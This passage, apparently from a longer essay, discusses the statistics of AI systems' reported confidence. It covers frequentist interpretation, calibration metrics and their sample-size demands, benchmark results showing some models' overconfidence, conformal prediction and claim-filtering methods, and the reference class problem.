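On Neyman's account, we can say only that the interval from 100 to 126 contains θ or that it does not. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, argues that other statements are legitimate too. In one of Lee's examples, a patient tests positive for flu, which 10% of patients have. The test detects 75% of flu cases and wrongly flags 2% of patients without flu. Among 1,000 patients, 75 will have flu and test positive and 18 will test positive without having it, so about 81% of those who test positive have flu. It would be strange for a doctor to ignore the 81% just because this patient either has flu or does not.

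Lee argues formally that Neyman's model contains both kinds of probability. Let Z be 1 if a 95% interval contains θ and 0 if it does not. Before we take the data into account, P(Z = 1) = 0.95. Given the data X, P(Z = 1 | X) is 0 or 1, depending on the value of θ, and the average of these zeros and ones over all possible samples is 0.95. Nobody who needs the interval knows which value applies. Lee concludes that insisting on "either it does or it doesn't" is a choice to use the most detailed description available, and that the mathematics does not require it.

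This much seems right, but Lee also argues that knowing an interval's ends need not change the probability that it contains θ. If the data can take only a limited number of values, an interval with the same ends will eventually turn up again, and under the model that later use will still have had a 95% chance of success in advance. But if θ is fixed, intervals with the same ends either all contain it or all miss it, so their long-run success rate cannot be 95%. That rate applies to all the intervals the rule produces, taken together.

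The flu example also differs slightly from Neyman's case, because the patient comes from a population in which 10% have flu, whereas Neyman's parameter is a constant with no such background rate. A frequentist can get around this by randomly picking one of the 500 intervals at the 95% level. About 475 of them succeed, so the one picked has roughly a 95% chance of having succeeded, though that chance now comes from the random selection.

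An AI system's answers are more like the patients than the parameter, because answers marked "90% sure" form a group in which someone can count how many are right. Lee's conclusion therefore applies more easily to reported confidence than to confidence intervals. But reported confidence shares the flu test's weakness, since the fraction of answers that are right can change with the mix of questions. If only 1% of patients had flu, a positive result from the same test would mean a 27% chance of flu instead of 81%.

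Lee proposes taking extra information into account only when it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Sometimes the data show that an interval has failed. In Neyman's example with ten random numbers, a statistician could use their mean, m, and report the range from 1.54m to 2.86m, which also has a level of about 90%. Suppose nine of the numbers are 10 and the other is 100. The mean is 19 and the interval runs from about 29 to 54, but θ must be at least 100, so the interval does not contain it. Lee accepts that the stated level can be the wrong figure in such cases, and suggests asking how often similar intervals succeed. By that standard, a physicist who has just made an imprecise measurement in Cox's example should say 39%, not 68%. A user who can tell that a question is hard should expect the assistant to be right 70% of the time, even when it says "90% sure".

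## Calibration and how much a test sample shows about it

The assistant in the running example was perfectly calibrated on its test, but its constant 90% did not help users decide which answers to check. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that a system is perfectly calibrated exactly when it sorts cases into groups, by any rule, and reports each group's true success rate. If every case goes into one group, the system always reports the base rate, as the assistant did. If easy and hard questions form separate groups, it reports 95% and 70% respectively, which helps users decide what to check.

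Calibration also differs from accuracy. A system that guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence is calibrated, although three quarters of its answers are wrong.

The constant 90% lacks discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The assistant's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The version that reports 95% and 70% would score 0.72 on the same test.

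A system can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had the model DeepSeek Flash answer trivia questions and, in a second step, estimate the probability that each answer was right. On 99 questions, its AUROC was 0.920, but its average estimate was 77.6%, while 90.9% of its answers were right. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate would leave it unchanged.

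### Two scores and the trouble with bins

Suppose a test has n answers. Let pᵢ be the reported confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|,

where bin b contains n_b answers with average confidence p̄_b, and a share ȳ_b of them are right. The Brier score needs no bins:

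Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. These are the long-run values for the two versions of the assistant:

| | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 90%, in the test | 0 | 0.090 |
| 95% or 70%, in the test | 0 | 0.080 |
| Always 90%, in use | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 95% or 70%, in use | 0 | 0.129 |

The Brier score rewards the more informative version, and a system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. But the score measures more than calibration. The second version is calibrated in both populations, yet its score gets worse in use because the questions are harder.

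ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank models on ConfidenceBench by Brier score and treat a lower score as better calibration, which is only partly right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score among the models, 0.103. Gemini had the higher ECE, 0.086 against 0.069, and presumably made up for it by being right more often. A human volunteer scored slightly worse than either model, at 0.105, but had the lowest ECE of all, 0.053.

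A different weakness of the ECE is that the result depends on the bins. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) discusses an extreme case that carries over to an AI assistant. Suppose 75% of an assistant's answers are right, and it reports 74% confidence whenever it is right and 76% whenever it is wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 26 points for the three quarters of answers reported at 74% and 76 points for the rest, so the true ECE is 0.385. But a bin from 70% to 80% contains all the answers, with an average confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 75%, so the binned ECE is 0.005.

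Errors within a bin can cancel this way when the bin contains more than one confidence figure, so wide bins tend to make the ECE too low. Small samples tend to make it too high, because a bin's accuracy will differ a little from its average confidence by chance even if the system is perfectly calibrated, and the formula adds up these differences without regard to sign. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 200 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, its expected ECE would be about 0.07. The lowest ECE of any model on ConfidenceBench, which has 200 questions, was 0.067. Real models report high confidence figures more often than low ones, which reduces the effect of chance, but a good part of the best scores may still be noise.

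Narrower bins reduce the first bias and increase the second. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) compared binned estimates with the known true error in four artificial cases. The estimates were very good in three cases, but in the fourth they stayed far from the true error however much data the researchers added.

### How many answers a test needs

To estimate the accuracy in one bin to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

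n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

independent answers in that bin, where p is the true accuracy. For a 90% bin and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0004, or about 860. A bin near 50% needs about 2,400, because outcomes vary most there. Ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% need about 16,000 answers in total, even if each bin receives exactly the number it needs.

The number of answers in each bin depends on how often the system reports that level of confidence. If it reports about 60% on only one question in twenty, the tester has to ask about 46,000 questions to collect the 2,300 answers that this bin requires. In the running example, 1,000 questions were enough for the developer only because every answer carried the same confidence. If the answers had been spread evenly over ten bins, the 90% bin would have held 100, with a margin of 6 points.

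Ten separate 95% intervals also leave a substantial chance that at least one is wrong. Gupta and colleagues give a formula that covers all the bins at once. With B bins and probability at least 1 − α, the true accuracy π_b in every bin satisfies

|π_b − ȳ_b| ≤ √(2V_b ln(3B/α)/n_b) + 3 ln(3B/α)/n_b,

where V_b is ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b). For ten bins and α = 0.05, a 90% bin now needs about 4,600 answers for a margin of 2 points. Part of the increase pays for covering ten bins together. The rest pays for a bound that is valid at any sample size, whereas the first formula relies on an approximation.

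### What holds whatever the distribution

The formula from Gupta and colleagues is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any population, as long as the test cases are independent draws from the population that the claim is about. Developers can also use it to repair a badly calibrated system through histogram binning, in which they replace each reported figure with the share of right answers in its bin. The new figures are then calibrated to within the margin in the formula.

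This guarantee requires bins. Gupta and colleagues prove that no distribution-free guarantee of good calibration is possible for methods that never merge different scores. One such method is temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by a single fitted number. If scores vary continuously, a test almost never contains the same score twice, so the tester sees one outcome per score and cannot calculate a frequency. The test cannot rule out that answers scored 0.9013 are always right and answers scored 0.9014 are always wrong. At the 95% level, no such method can guarantee a margin below 22.5 percentage points for every population, however large the test.

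This is less of a problem for confidence that a model states in words or whole numbers than for confidence that developers calculate from its output probabilities. A scale from 0 to 100 has only 101 values, and most models use far fewer, as their habit of answering in multiples of 5% shows.

Ciosek and colleagues show that a developer can get around the impossibility by assuming that the curve relating confidence to accuracy does not swing up and down too much, which is true if higher confidence always means a higher chance of being right. A developer who won't assume this can smooth the curve by adding a small random amount to each score. In three tests, this barely affected how well the models classified cases. Either way, the developer can calculate an upper limit on the true ECE, but even the better method needs about 10 million samples to get within 0.01 or 0.02 of the true value.

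Another option is to use a measure that is easier to estimate. Rossellini and colleagues want a measure to be testable, so that a finite sample can estimate it reliably, and actionable, so that a low value protects people who act on the reported confidence. The ECE is actionable but, for continuous scores, not testable without further assumptions. The distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated system is testable but not actionable. For example, the assistant that reports 74% when right and 76% when wrong is only one point away from a calibrated assistant that always reports 75%, so its distance is tiny. But a user who accepts only answers with at least 75% confidence will accept every wrong answer and reject every right one.

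Rossellini and colleagues propose the Cutoff Calibration Error. For each range of confidence, they average yᵢ − pᵢ over all answers, counting answers outside the range as zero. The error is the largest absolute value of this average across all ranges. It is 0.195 for the 74/76 assistant, so it detects the problem. A low value also guarantees that a user who acts when confidence is above some cutoff could not do much better with a different cutoff.

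The measure is testable in theory, but the proven error bound is loose. With 95% probability, the estimate from n answers is within about 22.4/√n of the true value. For 1,000 answers, that margin is 0.71, which is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 1.3 million answers. The typical error is probably much smaller than the bound.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) presents a calibration measure that also protects users against rules more complicated than a single cutoff, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the measure rankECE is testable and actionable. Better measures reduce the number of answers a tester needs, but the answers still have to come from the right population.

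### Where the questions come from

All these margins depend on the assumption that test questions are random draws from a larger population, which Miller openly assumes and calls a "super-population". Anyone who uses a benchmark to estimate what NIST calls generalized accuracy needs the same assumption. The test results cannot confirm it, so support for it has to come from how the questions were chosen.

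Some test samples do justify a margin of error. Meyer and colleagues used a random number generator to pick 100 questions from the first 1,000 in part of a trivia collection, later dropping one whose answer was disputed. Their sample justifies a margin of error for those 1,000 questions, but it doesn't justify any conclusion about medical questions, or even about trivia that the collection's makers would not have included.

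ConfidenceBench has no such list. Its first author wrote all 200 questions by hand, 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The population is at best the questions that this author might have written, which is hypothetical in the way Fisher complained about. The result also depends on the choice to split the questions equally between categories. The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (ECE 0.344), was badly overconfident about spatial reasoning and word recall but slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts, so its average overconfidence would change with the mix.

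The plus-or-minus figures that ffrench-Constant and colleagues publish measure how much results varied when each of 15 models answered the same 200 questions three times. They do not measure the uncertainty that comes from sampling the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 74.5% right in every run, so its accuracy appears as 74.5% plus or minus 0.0. If the questions were 200 random draws from a larger population, the usual 95% margin would be about 6 points. That margin is closer to what most readers want to know, unless they care only about these 200 questions.

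The assumption is still useful when there is little evidence for it, because the margin of error is then a rough minimum. If another 200 questions by the same author could easily change the result by 6 points, the test can hardly be more precise about questions from other people.

### One model, calibrated and overconfident

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about the calibration of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, found it almost perfectly calibrated. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found that it reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time.

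Kim and colleagues showed 19 models 198 portraits, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or AI-generated and how confident the model was. The set contained 66 photographs and two AI imitations of each, one by ChatGPT-4o and one by Imagen 3. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 92.8% of them correctly, with a 95% interval of 89.8% to 95.8%, and its average confidence was 0.1 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

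That comparison makes the model look slightly better calibrated than it was. The 92.8% is a balanced accuracy, which gives photographs half the weight although they make up a third of the images, whereas the average confidence counts every image equally. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 98.5% of the time on photographs, 93.9% on Imagen 3's portraits and 80.3% on ChatGPT-4o's. Counting every image equally, its accuracy was 90.9%, and the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy was about 2 points. A small average gap, like the frequentist principle, is a weaker condition than calibration, so the evidence supports only the claim that the model was close to calibrated on average.

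Sánchez gave models a folder of invented financial documents and tools to search it, then had them answer 41 questions three times each. In the easier condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the question. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, with an average of 98.5%, and 82.9% were right. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval for its accuracy of about 75% to 89%. This interval is too narrow, because three attempts at one question tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the 123 answers would give only as much information as 41 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 69% to 91%, still well below 98.5%. With irrelevant documents added to the folder, accuracy fell to 78.9% and average confidence hardly changed.

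The grading is a bigger worry than the sample size. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some right answers because they wrote a date or an amount in an unexpected form. Accepting these forms changed 46 of about 1,470 answers, across all the models and conditions, from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions also proved to be defective. When right answers are marked wrong, a model looks overconfident. Meyer and colleagues had the same problem. After they hand-checked the answers marked wrong, the accuracy of their two models rose from 86% and 88% to 90.9% and 91.9%. But removing the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol would require 19 of its 21 wrong answers to be right, so the gap is probably real but smaller than 16 points.

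The portraits and the financial questions also differ in almost every respect, including the prompt. Sánchez's paper contains a better comparison, because five of the models also took a quiz in which they read values off charts. It had 34 questions, each in three variants. These are the differences between average confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Chart quiz | Financial documents, easier condition |
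| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | +0.8 | +15.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | −7.8 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | −6.2 | +5.4 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | −1.5 | +12.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | +13.5 | +14.7 |

Every model's confidence was higher relative to its accuracy on the documents than on the charts, and three of the five went from underconfident to overconfident. The faulty grading would shift all five in this direction, but only by about 3 points on average, and four of the shifts were 10 points or more. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 97.9% confidence on the charts and 98.5% on the documents, so nearly all of its shift came from lower accuracy.

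The financial questions are a mixture, like the easy and hard questions in the running example. Sánchez labels each with the number of linked look-ups it is meant to require. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on all 24 answers to questions with two look-ups and on 25 of 27 with three, but on only 39 of 51 with four and 14 of 21 with five. A firm whose analysts mostly ask questions with two or three look-ups would find the model's "98% sure" roughly correct. On questions with four or five, the model was right 74% of the time and never reported less than 90% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore overconfident by 16 points on this mix of questions, and a different mix would give a different figure.

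The wording of the request for confidence also affects the response, so the prompt is part of the system being tested. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request in two equivalent ways and asked again about the same answers, the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of them crossed an 80% threshold.

Calibration doesn't always worsen this much on a harder population. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports on three models that predicted their success on computer tasks before attempting them, using one set of 100 tasks and a harder set of 89. All three were overconfident on both sets, by 13, 22 and 38 points on the first and by 15, 24 and 41 on the second. The middle model, Tmax-9B, had a success rate of 55.1% on the first set and 31.5% on the second, but its predictions fell by nearly as much. Its confidence was much too high on both sets but followed difficulty well. GPT-5.6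 Sol's confidence was about right on the charts, but it barely changed when the questions got harder. A test on a single population cannot show whether a system's confidence will fall when it moves to a harder one.

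## Exchangeability and prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Checking calibration at every level of confidence takes thousands of graded answers. Conformal prediction needs only about a hundred, but offers a more modest guarantee. It turns any model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Its main assumption is that the graded cases and the new case are exchangeable.

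Cases Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, meaning that (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) for every permutation σ. Suppose an urn holds 100 slips, each with one of the assistant's answers, and 10 of the answers are wrong. Someone draws the slips at random without replacement. The first slip has a 10% chance of being a wrong answer, and so does the last, because each slip is equally likely to be drawn at any point. The draws are exchangeable but not independent, since if the first answer is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong drops to 9/99, or 9.1%. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption.

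Exchangeable cases need not be a sample from a real population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) discusses Pólya's urn, which might start with one white and one black marble. Each marble drawn goes back in with another of the same colour, so the contents change with every draw and there is no fixed population. Still, white then black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, the same as black then white. For longer sequences too, the probability depends only on how many marbles of each colour are drawn, not on their order.

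The share of white marbles settles at a different value each time someone runs Pólya's scheme. De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two-valued results behaves as if someone had picked a rate at random and then made independent draws at that rate. Exchangeability therefore doesn't determine the long-run frequency, and the guarantee of conformal prediction relies instead on all orderings of the data being equally likely.

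### Building a prediction set

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The most practical version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate cases for training and calibration. Suppose a model assigns a probability to each option in a four-option question, and a developer wants sets of options that contain the right one 90% of the time. The developer has 99 graded questions that were not used in training.

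1. Score each graded question as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cutoff. In general, with n graded cases and a target of 1 − α, the cutoff is the score with rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new question, compute the score that each option would have if it were right, and include every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

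If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every option that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives one option 97%, the set contains only that option. When the probabilities are 50%, 30%, 12% and 8%, it contains the first two.

The proof ranks the score of the new question's right option among the 99 others. The model and the scoring rule were already fixed, so if the 100 questions are exchangeable, their scores are too. Assuming no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right option exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, that is, when its rank among all 100 is 90 or lower. The set therefore contains the right option with probability 90/100.

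For other sample sizes the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The denominator is n + 1 because the new case counts as one of the group. With 100 graded questions the developer has to use the 91st score, since the 90th would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. With fewer than nine questions, k is larger than n, and only the set containing every option guarantees 90% coverage.

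The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is bad. If its probabilities were noise, the sets would still contain the right option 90% of the time, but they would also contain each wrong option 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention an even less useful method, which returns every possible answer with probability 90% and no answer otherwise. It also has 90% coverage, so a developer should report the size of the sets alongside their coverage.

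The developer has to choose the scoring rule before using the graded questions. A developer who tries two models on those questions and keeps the one with the smaller errors can no longer rely on the guarantee, because the choice favours a model that happened to do well on them.

### The coverage of a single cutoff

The 90% coverage is an average over both new questions and calibration samples. In practice, a developer usually calibrates once and applies the same cutoff to every new question. The developer therefore cares about the coverage of that one cutoff, which depends on which 99 questions they happened to grade.

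Suppose the questions are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous. Let F(s) be the coverage of a cutoff s, which is the probability that a new question's right option scores s or less. Applying F to the 99 calibration scores gives 99 independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The cutoff is the 90th smallest score, so its coverage is the 90th smallest of these numbers. This coverage has a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 0.03.

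| Graded cases | Rank of the cutoff | Standard deviation of coverage | Range for 95% of calibration samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 90th | 3.0 points | 83% to 95% |
| 999 | 900th | 0.95 points | 88% to 92% |
| 9,999 | 9,000th | 0.3 points | 89.4% to 90.6% |

With 99 graded questions, about 46% of calibration samples give a cutoff whose coverage is below 90%. A developer with an unlucky sample might get a cutoff with 85% coverage, and the share of answers covered over a million uses would then be near 85%.

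A developer who wants more protection can use a tolerance region, a set that reaches a stated coverage for a stated share of calibration samples. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) traces this idea to statistical work of the 1940s. In the example, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% for about 97% of calibration samples, but it makes the prediction sets larger.

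Exchangeability alone is not enough for these results. Suppose the urn's 100 slips hold every question that will ever come up, and the developer draws 99 of them for calibration. Those 99 determine which slip is left, so the prediction set either contains its right answer or does not. Coverage is 100% for 90 of the 100 possible calibration samples and 0% for the other 10. The average is still 90%, as the theorem requires, but no single calibration sample has 90% coverage.

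### Removing claims from a response

Nobody can list and score every reply a chatbot might give to an open question, as they could with four multiple-choice options. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead make the reply less specific until it is probably right. A language model splits the reply into claims, a scoring method gives each one a confidence score, and the system deletes those that score too low.

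To choose the cutoff, the developer grades every claim in the replies to a set of calibration prompts. For each reply, the developer records the score of the highest-scoring false claim, since a filter must delete every claim up to that score to leave only true ones. With 99 replies and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest of these scores, and the system keeps only claims that score above it. By the same argument from ranks as before, if the new prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, the probability that every remaining claim is true is at least 90%.

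Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three collections and grading the claims themselves. Their best method for scoring claims generated five more replies to the same prompt and counted how many supported each claim. About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims at first, and deleting around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On questions from Google searches, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct replies by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth produced a similar gain.

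They also split each collection in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average result was very close to the target, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of that variation comes from having only 25 prompts in each test half, but a cutoff based on 25 prompts is also quite unreliable.

A reply with no claims left counts as correct. In one example, the filter deleted everything GPT-4 had written about a Colombian high jumper, so the user would have seen only a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*) found that high factuality targets often produce empty or uninformative replies. They recommend also reporting how many replies keep at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims are enough to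 answer the question.

The standard filter can delete most of a model's correct claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two small open models with a target of 80%. The filter met the target on average, though not on every topic. But it deleted 82% of the correct claims made by one model, Mistral 7B, and left fewer than four claims per reply. The main problem was probably that the scores did not separate false claims from true ones well. On a measure of this separation, the best method reached 0.36 for Mistral 7B, where random scores got 0.19 and perfect ones would get 1. Better scores would let a filter meet the same target while deleting fewer claims.

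Deleting claims one at a time also works less well for reasoning than for biographies. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) explains that each step in an argument needs the steps before it, so deleting one may leave a true conclusion without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to cover this, but it requires knowing which steps depend on which. The remaining claims may also not read well together, and according to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), having a language model rewrite them can bring false claims back in. It proposes calibrating how the model generates replies instead.

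Researchers have also changed what they guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026) limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain in a description of an image. If one claim in ten is false, that counts as a 10% error, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto would count the whole reply as wrong. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) instead aims to produce a set of candidate replies that includes at least one correct reply at the stated rate. Two products advertising "90% conformal factuality" could therefore offer quite different guarantees.

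### Why this is not calibrated confidence

Conformal prediction fixes the confidence figure in advance and adjusts the answer to fit it, whereas a calibrated system gives an answer and adjusts the figure. If the target is 90%, every filtered reply comes with the same 90%, whether it is a single obvious fact or a long list of obscure ones. In this respect, conformal prediction resembles the assistant that always says "90% sure". The size of a prediction set or the number of deleted claims gives a user some idea of the difficulty, but neither is a probability.

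The scores can be badly calibrated. If a developer halves every claim's score, the cutoff halves as well and the system deletes the same claims. So the guarantee does not imply that claims with a score of 0.9 are true 90% of the time. It does not even imply that 90% of the remaining claims are true, because it applies to whole replies, and the replies that fail may be long and full of errors.

This also explains why conformal prediction can work with continuous scores, even though Gupta and colleagues proved that distribution-free calibration is impossible for them. Conformal prediction needs only one frequency to be correct, which is how often the right answer scores no higher than the cutoff, so a hundred cases are enough. Calibration requires a correct frequency at each of infinitely many scores.

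### What has to repeat

The theorem's guarantee is about an imagined long run in which someone repeats the entire procedure. Each time, they draw 99 graded cases and one new case, compute a cutoff and check whether the set contains the right answer. The repetitions can involve unrelated problems, as in Neyman's mixed long run, as long as each new case is exchangeable with its own 99.

The 90% also has a meaning that does not depend on a long run. Suppose someone knows the 100 cases but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one, and the method succeeds for exactly 90 of the 100 possibilities. This is a count over a finite group, much like the count of possible divisions that Höltgen and Williamson describe. It requires neither a limiting frequency nor a data-generating distribution, so it avoids most of the philosophical trouble with the sceptic's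 first premise. It still assumes that each of the 100 cases is equally likely to be the new one, and the sceptic's third premise, that deployment does not repeat the test population, is a reason to doubt that.

Calibration data cannot show whether the next question is exchangeable with the graded ones. Suppose that in one scenario all 100 questions are independent draws from the 80/20 mix of easy and hard questions. In another, the first 99 are, but the last is always hard. The 100 questions are exchangeable only in the first scenario, but the 99 graded questions have the same distribution in both, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. Grading a million questions would not help, because the next one could still be drawn differently.

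Data can, however, provide evidence against exchangeability. In a permutation test, a developer might compare the assistant's accuracy on earlier and later calibration questions, then shuffle the order many times and see how often the gap is at least as large. If it rarely is, the order probably mattered. Otherwise, the developer has found no sign of change so far, which is some reassurance about the next question but no guarantee. Once the developer has graded the new question, the rank of its score provides a little more evidence, because under exchangeability it would be the highest of the 100 scores only 1% of the time.

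A developer can ensure exchangeability among existing cases by choosing at random which ones to grade. Suppose the assistant answered 10,000 questions in January, and the developer grades 99 of them chosen at random. The guarantee then holds for a question chosen at random from the other 9,901, however strange January's questions were, because random selection makes every ordering of the 100 chosen questions equally probable. The developer did not sample from February's questions, so applying January's cutoff to them still requires assuming exchangeability.

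## Whether a guarantee applies to a single answer

A guarantee for a question chosen at random from January's is of limited use to someone who has one particular question. Suppose a user asks the assistant what dose of a drug to take for a rare disease, and it answers and adds "90% sure". The developer has graded 10,000 earlier answers, all marked "90% sure":

| Class of answers | Graded | Right | Success rate | 95% margin |
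| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | ±0.6 points |
| Medical answers | 2,000 | 1,700 | 85% | ±1.6 points |
| Answers about doses | 100 | 95 | 95% | ±4 points |
| Rare-disease answers | 50 | 30 | 60% | ±14 points |
| Doses for rare diseases | 2 | 2 | 100% | too few to say |

The new answer belongs to all five classes, so its chance of being right could be any of five figures, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Venn pointed out in 1866 that every individual has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that favours 60% over 85% and 90%, although with only 50 graded answers the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. But the advice gives no way to choose between 60% and 95%, because neither the rare-disease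 class nor the dose class contains the other, and only two graded answers belong to both.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a well-known example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as an attendee, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. But the counts show that he did pay. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, and there were only 10, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is. Knowing how the classes overlap was more useful here than choosing between them, but people rarely know this much about the overlap.

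Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates the metaphysical question of which figure is an event's real probability from the epistemological question of which figure someone should rely on. He answers the first by saying that probability always relates an event to a condition. The dose answer has a 60% chance of being right given that it concerns a rare disease and a 95% chance given that it concerns a dose, and these statements don't conflict. He concedes that the second question remains, so a user deciding whether to take the drug still has to choose which figure to rely on.

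### Why no method can cover every kind of case

A developer could avoid the choice of class by guaranteeing the success rate for every possible question. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why this is so hard. They imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 mmHg, using a method with 95% coverage. Conformal prediction can provide this as a marginal guarantee, meaning an average over all patients. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the doctor could be wrong about every one of them and right about everyone else. A conditional guarantee would rule this out. It requires

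P( Y ∈ C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every x,

where X stands for the patient's features, Y for the outcome and C(X) for the interval that the doctor reports.

Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that a method can satisfy this condition only by giving intervals of infinite expected length for almost every x that has no chance of recurring exactly. The idea of the proof is to change the world where nobody is looking. Take any distribution of patients and alter it only for those whose features are extremely close to x, so that they all have some outcome y. If the altered region is small enough, the doctor's data will almost certainly include nobody from it. The data then look the same as before, and so does the interval for x. But the guarantee covers the altered distribution too, so this interval has to contain y with probability at least 1 − α. Since y could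 have been any number, the interval must contain each number with at least that probability, and its expected length is

∫ P( y ∈ C(x) ) dy ≥ ∫ (1 − α) dy = ∞.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that answers multiple-choice questions with four options. To guarantee 90% coverage for every exact question, the system would have to include each option in its answer set at least 90% of the time, whether or not the option is right, so its sets would contain at least 3.6 of the four options on average. The exception is a question that people keep asking in exactly the same form, because the developer can collect data about it.

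Developers can still get weaker guarantees, such as coverage only for groups that make up at least a share δ of the population. A simple way is to make the method more cautious overall. If at most 0.5% of all intervals are wrong, then at most 5% are wrong for any tenth of the patients, even if every error falls in that tenth. But this makes the intervals very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every group of that size. Rare-disease answers are 0.5% of the assistant's record, so to guarantee 90% coverage for every group that small, the developer would need 99.95% coverage overall. With fewer than 1,999 graded questions, split conformal prediction would then return the set of all possible answers.

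Guarantees for groups are much easier to give when the groups are named in advance. A developer who collects 99 graded rare-disease questions and calibrates on them alone can guarantee 90% coverage for the next rare-disease question, if it is exchangeable with those 99. Barber and colleagues also give a method for groups of similar patients, and how well it works depends on how complicated the collection of groups is. A developer who assumes that similar cases have similar outcomes can achieve coverage for individual cases in the limit as the data grow, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

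### Calibration in many groups at once

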